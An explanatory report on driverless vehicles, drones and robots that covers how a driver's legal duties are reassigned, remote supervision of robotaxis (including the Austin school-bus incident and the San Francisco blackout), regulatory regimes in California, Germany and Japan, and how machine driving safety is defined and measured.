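# Driverless vehicles, drones and robots: oversight, liability and policing

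## What changes when a vehicle has no driver

In a driverless vehicle, software does all of the driving and nobody on board is responsible for it. Suppose a police officer sees one run a red light, pulls it over, and finds the driver's seat empty. There may be a passenger in the back, with no more say over the driving than a taxi passenger has. The officer can't inspect a licence or check whether the driver has been drinking, and has nobody to ticket or to warn about a closed road ahead.

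On 6 November 2026, a driverless taxi tried to get past highway patrol cars in San Francisco while officers were holding back freeway traffic, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The taxi belonged to Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google. A few days later, another Waymo taxi crossed the city with a parking ticket stuck to its windscreen, as Maxwell reported in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (2026). A human driver would presumably have removed the ticket before setting off.

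Traffic law developed on the assumption that a person drives each vehicle. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that sets common road rules for most of Europe and many other countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has let an automated driving system (hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving) satisfy that requirement if the system meets national technical rules and its use complies with national law. The United States never joined the treaty, but its states wrote their traffic codes on much the same assumption.

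### The driver's jobs in law

Details vary from place to place, but the person at the wheel generally has seven jobs, most of which have little to do with steering:

1. Drive with care. The driver keeps to speed limits and signals, and beyond the written rules owes other road users reasonable caution.
2. Obey directions. A police officer's hand signal overrides a green light.
3. Take the penalty for a traffic offence, which may mean a fine or points on a licence, and eventually the loss of the licence.
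4. Have insurance that covers harm to other people.
5. Keep the vehicle fit for the road, including its tyres, brakes, lights and load. An American lorry driver also has to put out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, after stopping on a highway.
6. Stop after a crash, help the injured, give a name and report what happened.
7. Face prosecution if the driving was bad enough.

Some of these jobs are easier to manage without a driver than others. Parking tickets still work because the city can pursue whoever registered the vehicle. Waymo collected 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to data that Maxwell cites, and it pays them through a city programme for fleets. Moving offences are harder because officers traditionally ticket the person who was driving. Only since July 2026 have California's officers had an equivalent for driverless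 cars, called a notice of noncompliance, which records the alleged violation against the manufacturer. The sixth job, helping an injured person such as a cyclist, still requires someone at the scene, and the company's nearest employee may be miles away.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, and regulators and journalists mostly use its numbers. At level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. Level 1 software helps with either steering or speed, and level 2 software handles both at once while the person keeps watching the road. At level 3 the software does all the driving in certain conditions and the person may look away, but must take over within a set time if the vehicle issues a transition demand, a formal request to resume driving. A level 4 vehicle can handle its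 own failures without a person taking over, though it still works only in certain places and conditions. A level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere a competent person could, but nobody has built one.

The important legal distinction is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the software helps by steering or braking, but a person on board must still watch the road and remains the driver, as with General Motors' Super Cruise. From level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does the whole driving task, so someone must determine who is responsible for it. Level 3 is the awkward case because responsibility may change hands during a trip. The California State Assembly's background paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists one company with permission to deploy a level 3 vehicle in the state, and that vehicle requires a human operator.

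Whether a vehicle counts as driverless depends more on who is responsible for it than on how well its software drives. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars driven by software. But London's transport authority licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout, as Popa explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Using the same software on the same streets without that driver would raise every question in the list above.

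### Where a system can drive, and how it stops

Engineers design an automated driving system for particular roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, known together as its operational design domain. A driverless taxi's domain might include city streets in rain but exclude snow. Regulators can also set some of these limits. California allows heavy driverless lorries only on specified routes, and generally bars them from local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and fuelling stations.

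A mapped boundary can't fully determine where a driverless vehicle should drive, because road conditions change within it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. Freeways were within the company's permitted area, but a lane that is clear one day can be full of workers and equipment the next. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes a statement in which the department cited "recurring incursions" into such zones.

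When a driverless vehicle cannot safely continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stopped state. Ideally it stops at the kerb or on the shoulder, but sometimes it stops wherever it is. California's rules require manufacturers to describe how their systems reach this condition. They also require a fallback that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop if a severe failure prevents the system from reaching it.

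A stop meant to minimise risk can protect the passenger but still obstruct or endanger other people. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic signals had gone out. They eventually finished their trips, according to the California State Assembly paper. A person in a stalled car can wave traffic round it or put it in neutral and push, but an empty car has nobody to do either. California therefore now requires companies to report every case in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a live traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it away.

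### The parties behind one trip

Without a driver, the seven jobs are split among a chain of companies and people, and any of them may have held the job that matters after an accident. A software developer creates the automated driving system. A vehicle maker supplies the body, brakes and steering. An operating company runs the fleet day to day, which includes charging and cleaning the cars and deciding when they are fit to go out. Its remote staff help vehicles in difficulty, usually by remote assistance, which means giving advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Someone owns the vehicle and someone insures it. The passenger pays the fare, wears a seat belt and otherwise has about as much responsibility as a bus passenger.

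Waymo fills several of these roles itself. It develops the software, runs the service and fits its driving system to vehicles at a plant in Mesa, Arizona (Waymo, 2026). Its remote staff are easy to overlook, which is why Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the word "autonomous". He told Sataua (2026) that there are many people behind the scenes.

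Driverless lorries divide the jobs among more companies, and the contract determines how. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, sells its system in two ways, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) on the financial news site 中财网. In the first, Aurora holds the operating permit, controls the lorry, carries the insurance and aims to earn more than $2 a mile. In the second, a haulage company buys and manages its own lorries and subscribes to the driving system, for which Aurora aims to charge more than 85 cents a mile. The haulage company presumably carries the insurance too. Aurora plans to move customers gradually to the subscription from 2027, and one of them, Hirschbach Motor Lines, intends to add 500 of the lorries to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. People injured by identical lorries running the same software could therefore have to claim against different companies,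 depending on a contract they had never seen.

Those companies face three kinds of legal consequence. Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. It usually depends on carelessness or a defective product, and an insurer usually pays. Criminal liability exposes a person, or sometimes a company, to punishment by the state, and prosecutors must prove the offence to a much higher standard. For serious offences, they generally have to show what the accused knew or intended, or how far the accused fell below proper conduct. A regulatory sanction is an agency's decision to restrict, suspend or withdraw permission to operate. An agency can impose one even if nobody was harmed. Waymo lost access to California's freeways although the company reported no collision or injury in the construction zone. A serious crash can lead to all three, each involving different evidence and different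 people who must answer for it.

### How many there are

Waymo runs the largest service in the United States. It had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In the same week of November, Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) reported 13 operating areas and Paoletto reported 15 cities. The counts may differ because one area can include more than one city.

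Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in under two years, from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh, 2026). Only that February, Waymo (2026) had put the number at more than 400,000. In November the company was still saying "more than half a million", so either growth had slowed or it had stopped updating the figure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a firmer figure for California from regulators' data. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state. If the national total is near half a million, about seven in ten Waymo rides take place under California's rules. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in the state are without a passenger, and an officer who stopped a car on one of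 those miles would find nobody inside to talk to.

Thirty-six companies hold California permits to test autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58. According to the California State Assembly paper, only six have ever received a permit to test without a driver.

Driverless lorries are far rarer. Aurora had five running in the autumn of 2025 and expected ten by the end of that year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025); its target for the end of 2026 is 200. Its lorries had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), when Waymo's driverless total was about 270 million. One of Aurora's partners had asked for an observer on board, so a lorry described as driverless could still have a person in it. Aurora said in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026)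 that the next generation would run without an observer. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that those lorries entered service in July. Aurora's rival Kodiak had not begun driverless long-haul service by September, but said it would do so before the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

China's best-known service is Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu. It gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, and operated in 22 cities worldwide that October, China Daily reported. Those numbers are a year old and have probably changed a good deal. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Britain opened a permit scheme for services without a driver in May 2026, but by early September no operator in London had completed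 even the scheme's first stage. The city's only robotaxis were therefore the Wayve and Uber cars, each with a responsible human inside.

### Aircraft, ships and pavement robots

Automating other machines removes a different person but leaves similar jobs to fill. An aircraft's pilot in command answers for the flight. Most drones still have such a pilot, standing on the ground with a controller. Cases are harder when one pilot looks after many aircraft, or when software flies with nobody ready to step in. A ship's master answers for the vessel and must also go to the aid of people in distress at sea, which is difficult to do from an office ashore. A pavement delivery robot replaces a courier on foot rather than a driver. It moves among pedestrians at about their pace, often without a number plate, so anyone it knocks over and injures may first have to find out whose robot it was.

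## How remote staff supervise driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless vehicles keep staff in offices, sometimes thousands of miles away, to answer questions that a vehicle sends when its software can't make sense of a scene. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. The letters are in a single document, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Nearly all of the remote staff do remote assistance, in which the vehicle keeps driving itself. Remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, is much rarer.

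### One request, step by step

Waymo has published the most detail on remote supervision. In an example from its *Fleet response* (2024), a car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and the driving system sends a question to a pool of remote agents about which lane the cones are meant to close. A request doesn't always mean the car is stuck. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system also sends requests when it could continue confidently but more context might help, and some requests are only to check whether the cabin is dirty.

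The request goes to an available agent who holds Waymo's certificate for that type of question. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. The answer is often simple, such as "yes" or "the left lane". An agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it. The exchange usually takes seconds. The agent then returns to the pool and takes a question from a different car, leaving nobody watching the first one.

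While it waits for an agent's reply, the software keeps assessing the road. Waymo wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. If a reply does arrive, the software checks it against current sensor data. In a video Waymo published, a car held off on an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, and set off once the road was clear. If no advice gets the car moving, Waymo sends someone to retrieve it.

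Other companies arrange the exchange slightly differently. Motional, which is testing robotaxis in Las Vegas, has its cars stop first and send a plan, which the agent approves or replaces. Aurora's lorries must stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at changing lanes to get round them.

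### Remote driving at walking pace

Tesla's letter says that its remote staff may go beyond giving advice and take direct control of a car as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and its software then limits them to 10 mph. This is meant to get a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. An agent who sets a stopped car moving is arguably doing more than advising it. As of February 2026, agents had used the tool only in training.

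There is a decent case for allowing some remote driving. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped sideways across a street in Austin, Texas, during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer had to get in and drive the car to a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. With a good connection, a remote driver might have cleared the street sooner.

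### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent the seven companies 14 questions on 3 February 2026. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) is based on their answers and their replies to follow-up inquiries. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figures a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging its software because so many requests resolve themselves. Markey had asked both how often vehicles request help and what share of those requests changes the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo also withheld the second figure, although it would have met the company's objection to the first.

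The companies were more open about where their staff work and, in most cases, about the delay on the connection.

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where remote staff work | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 (worst case 500) | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
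| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | No |

Waymo is the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, hold Philippine driving licences and learn American road rules in training. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, police contact and other complex events.

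Senator Markey's office objects to the use of remote staff abroad, arguing that a foreign driving licence is no substitute for an American one, that distance adds delay, and that foreign law may govern the data. It also found no federal standard for remote supervision. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and began drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

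How much the delay matters depends on what the remote agent is doing. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so it travels about 7 metres in the 250 milliseconds a picture takes to reach the agent. If the agent then needs two seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car covers another 58 metres, plus 7 more while the answer travels back. The total is about 73 metres, of which network delay accounts for about 14. Moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would cut the total by about 6 metres. Most of the distance comes from the agent's decision time, which a faster network can't reduce. At that speed the vehicle has to avoid collisions by itself, as the companies say it does.

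Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote assistance, because a remote driver must react continuously to what the screen shows. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, while nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla's low speed cap helps, since a car at 10 mph moves only about a metre in a quarter of a second. Still, it is odd that Tesla gave no delay figure, since it is the only company whose staff may drive remotely, though only as a last resort.

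### Advice or control

The companies' main defence is that their staff only advise the vehicle, which does the driving and will reject any unsafe suggestion. In 2025 Waymo had an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, check its agents' work against an industry consortium's best-practice document. The auditor concluded that the work met the definition of remote assistance. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, disagrees. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators.

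An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 tested the defence. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

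A Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent replied "No". The Waymo car then moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is not known what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong. Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and a delay of a quarter of a second would hardly have mattered because the car was stopped in front of a bus whose signals stayed on.

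The incident shows a limit to the claim that vehicles reject bad advice. A car can reject a path with a cyclist in it because its own sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the agent was answering a question the software needed help with, so the software had much less to check the answer against. The agent did not steer the car, but the agent's one-word answer determined whether it stayed stopped.

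Waymo had already recalled its software over a similar fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus would set off again before the bus's signals were off. Waymo said the update had reached every affected car by mid-November 2025, two months before the incident on East Oltorf Street. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a query on 9 November 2026 into whether the update was adequate, because most of the known violations came after the update.

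### When every car asks at once

Seventy agents may be plenty for 3,000 cars on an ordinary day. Suppose, for illustration, that each car sends one request for help an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. The fleet then generates 1,500 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 25 agents. If a problem affects the whole fleet, so that every car sends a request within the same ten minutes and each takes two minutes to handle, the work would occupy 600 agents, 24 times as many. With only 70 on duty, the queue would grow far faster than they could clear it.

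The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a substation fire and reached nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had added these checks out of caution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

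Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, gives the fullest timeline. Waymo reported that the first traffic signals failed around noon and that its cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to remote staff rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

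Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these stops were due to traffic, not dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 retrievals, which fits that percentage. SFCTA also reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but that is more than the 829 cars in the area, so it probably counted stops as cars.

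San Francisco's dispatchers had trouble getting through to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. They called it 31 times, the head of the city's emergency department testified, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) also reported. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. California has since required companies to staff an emergency line that answers within 30 seconds.

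At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. This count may be incomplete, since San Francisco told the state regulator that its own records could not fully show the effect on emergency response.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspected a queuing problem before Waymo had explained the jams. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the industry is poor at sorting and reassigning requests when staff have more than they can handle, and that this can cause much worse delays than the shortage of staff alone would. Some cars were also blocking others, so an agent might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard when software treats each car separately. Smith adds that a car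 that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3 and not level 4. Waymo's account to the Commission gives this some support. The company said that its cars "wait until their requests are addressed" at traffic lights that are out, and if a car must wait for a person's answer, that person is giving permission more than advice.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars need to request help. Staff can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests about traffic signals without power, and a sudden rise in such requests triggers an internal alert. At the hearing, the company declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond or how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet. It had published its number of remote operators and its fleet size two weeks earlier.

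### What the law requires of remote staff

California's 2026 rules cover both remote drivers and remote assistants, and allow assistants to give a vehicle a new goal as well as advice. Drivers and assistants need training and a valid driving licence. The Department of Motor Vehicles has confirmed to the State Assembly that the licence can be a foreign one. They must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. Because assistants can stop a car, they have some control over it, so "advice, not control" is no longer a fully accurate description of their job in California, Waymo's largest state.

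Limits on working hours are less consistent. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, the same limit as ordinary lorry drivers. Remote drivers of cars have no limit, although a taxi driver in California must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, but the lorry limit doesn't apply to them because they only assist rather than drive.

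German law is more specific about what the remote person decides. Since 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid white line to pass a broken-down van, it must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may then release the manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if doing so would endanger anyone. Supervisors must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers after a safety stop. They don't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must make sure that the supervisor fulfils these duties.

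Under amendments to Japan's Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023, a company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission to run a driverless service and must appoint a supervisor. The supervisor either rides in the vehicle or monitors it from a remote station with live video and sound. If the monitoring equipment fails, the supervisor must end the driverless operation immediately. After a crash, even a remote supervisor must alert the fire service and the police and send someone to the scene.

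### How much human oversight should remain

Human approval of risky steps probably works best in the narrow cases that German law picks out, where the vehicle has already stopped safely and must break a rule to go on. Even then, a flood or a power cut could leave hundreds of vehicles waiting for approval at once. The argument for requiring approval of every risky step is that people are good at odd situations and can take the blame if they decide badly. The blackout counts heavily against such a general rule, because cars that could already handle a dark signal stood in the road waiting for someone to agree. Austin also counts against it, because the person there was wrong.

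Another view is that people should leave the vehicle alone but be able to intervene. This prevents a crash only if somebody notices the danger in time, and people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation recreates this problem. The designer gives the easy work to the machine and leaves a person to monitor it and take over when it fails, with less practice than before. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, apply that argument to drivers who use driver assistance and must supervise software whose workings they can't see.

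Unlike those drivers, Waymo's remote agents don't have to watch a screen for problems, because the car alerts them when it needs help. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, but the agents begin each request without having followed the drive. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study of 26 safety drivers, people who sit in test vehicles ready to take over, who had learned to brake or steer early to make up for their software's weaknesses. An agent who deals with each car for a few seconds has little chance to learn such weaknesses. Relying on the car to request help also does nothing about mistakes that the car fails to detect. Being able to stop a vehicle remotely is still useful, but it will often depend on a passenger, a police officer or a dispatcher noticing the problem and reaching the remote staff.

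On the remaining view, an organisation is answerable for the whole operation, including how many staff it employs and what questions its cars send them. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a way to judge this. Their account of meaningful human control sets two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to hold a steering wheel or watch a screen. As Mukherjee and colleagues summarise them, "tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of its surroundings, and "tracing" requires that its actions can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. On the original account, that person must also understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it.

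In Austin, the car correctly stopped for children boarding a bus, but moved again after a remote agent answered its question. The agent was not solely responsible for the failure. People at Waymo had chosen to ask a yes-or-no question and to let a single "No" release the car. The company also measures its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests. In San Francisco, no individual agent seems to have done anything wrong. Managers and engineers made the decisions that mattered, which were to keep an old confirmation check as the fleet grew, to staff for ordinary demand, and to wait until 5:55 p.m. to suspend the service. They had far more information and time than any agent has.

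Holding the organisation answerable, with a person able to stop the vehicle as a backstop, therefore fits both failures better than the alternatives do. However, a company can accept general responsibility without outsiders being able to check specific incidents, and current reporting allows this. California's new immobilisation reports cover only vehicles that someone had to retrieve or drive away, so at most about 63 of the 1,593 long stops in the blackout would have appeared in them. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo claims confidentiality for those figures in its quarterly reports. It released the blackout numbers voluntarily, as an exception.

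## How safe driving by a machine is defined and measured

Remote staff respond too slowly to prevent a collision, so someone must decide how well a driverless vehicle has to drive by itself before it is allowed on the road. The law mostly deals with human driving afterwards. A new driver passes a short test, and a court examines the driving only if something goes wrong. But the same software may drive thousands of cars, which would all share its faults, so regulators want a standard they can apply in advance.

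### Five possible standards

The simplest standard is to obey every traffic rule. An inspector can check that fairly easily, but good drivers sometimes break a rule for safety, for instance by crossing a solid line to give a cyclist more room. A car can also follow every rule and still drive badly, for example by braking hard for shadows.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. "Careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. It is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

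A third option is to compare the software with a model driver. Waymo uses one that is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking at the danger. Engineers can run both through the same simulated emergency and compare how they do. They can't easily derive a crash rate from the model, because nobody knows how many miles real people drive in that state.

Beating the human average requires only crash counts and mileage, so most of the published evidence uses that standard.

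The last possible standard is that the machine be as safe as is practicable, an idea used in British workplace law. A company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. This standard doesn't require comparing the machine with human drivers, and it becomes stricter as precautions get cheaper.

The same drive can pass some of these standards and fail others. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after a remote agent's mistake broke Texas law, so it fails the first standard. It also fails the British standard, because a careful driver would have waited. The result under the model-driver standard is unclear, because that comparison is about avoiding collisions and no child stepped out. The car arguably passes when compared with the average human driver, since five human drivers passed the same bus and the incident hurt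 nobody, leaving Waymo's injury rate unchanged. It probably fails the practicability standard, because Waymo had refused the school district's request to keep its cars away during bus hours.

### A formula for following distance

Engineers can write some parts of careful driving as equations. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving systems, published a set of them called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best known gives the gap a car must leave so that it can stop in time even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible:

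d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

- d is the minimum gap between the two cars, in metres. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.
- v is the speed of the following car and u the speed of the lead car, in metres per second.
- t is the following car's response time, in seconds.
- a is the most the following car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the braking the following car will at least apply afterwards.
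- B is the hardest braking the lead car might apply.

Suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s, about 45 mph, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². In that half-second it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. At 20 m/s, that is two seconds, the gap that driving instructors commonly teach.

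The safe following distance depends heavily on the values assumed. If the following car will also brake at 8 m/s², 13 metres is enough. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, closer to a human driver's, the required gap is 73 metres. Somebody has to choose these values, and the choice determines how cautious the car is. If the choice is cautious, other drivers in heavy traffic will pull into a 40-metre gap and the car will have to keep dropping back.

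The formula also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and measured its speed correctly, which is much of the difficulty in driving. It covers only two vehicles in one lane, and Mobileye wrote separate rules for sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians hidden from view. The gap may be too short if the lead car hits a wall, because it will then stop faster than any brakes allow. The formula doesn't protect the car from the driver behind, and a car that keeps the correct gap could still illegally pass a stopped school bus.

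### Waymo's crash record

Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles, to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). It calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check it. It includes every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the missing crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles rather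 than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, and counting it once would make human drivers look safer than they are.

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the account of every crash that companies reported from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

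| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Allowance for unreported human crashes | Yes | No |
| Reduction in injury crashes, all cities | 82% | 81% |
| San Francisco: human injury crashes per million miles | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| San Francisco: Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| San Francisco: reduction | 90% | 76% |

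The overall results agree closely, but the San Francisco rows show how much depends on the benchmark. Waymo's rate for human drivers there is more than five times the IIHS one. The allowance for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers a whole urban area and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars work. Waymo's adjustment is reasonable in principle, though it makes the result more sensitive to the company's modelling. The reduction is large with either benchmark, but for crashes of every severity in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. In Austin they found a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

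Empty cars also make driverless vehicles look safer in the injury figures, because there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to measure the effect across all companies. In a set of 167 driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Waymo's answer is that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer because airbag inflation depends on the force of the impact, whether or not anyone is inside.

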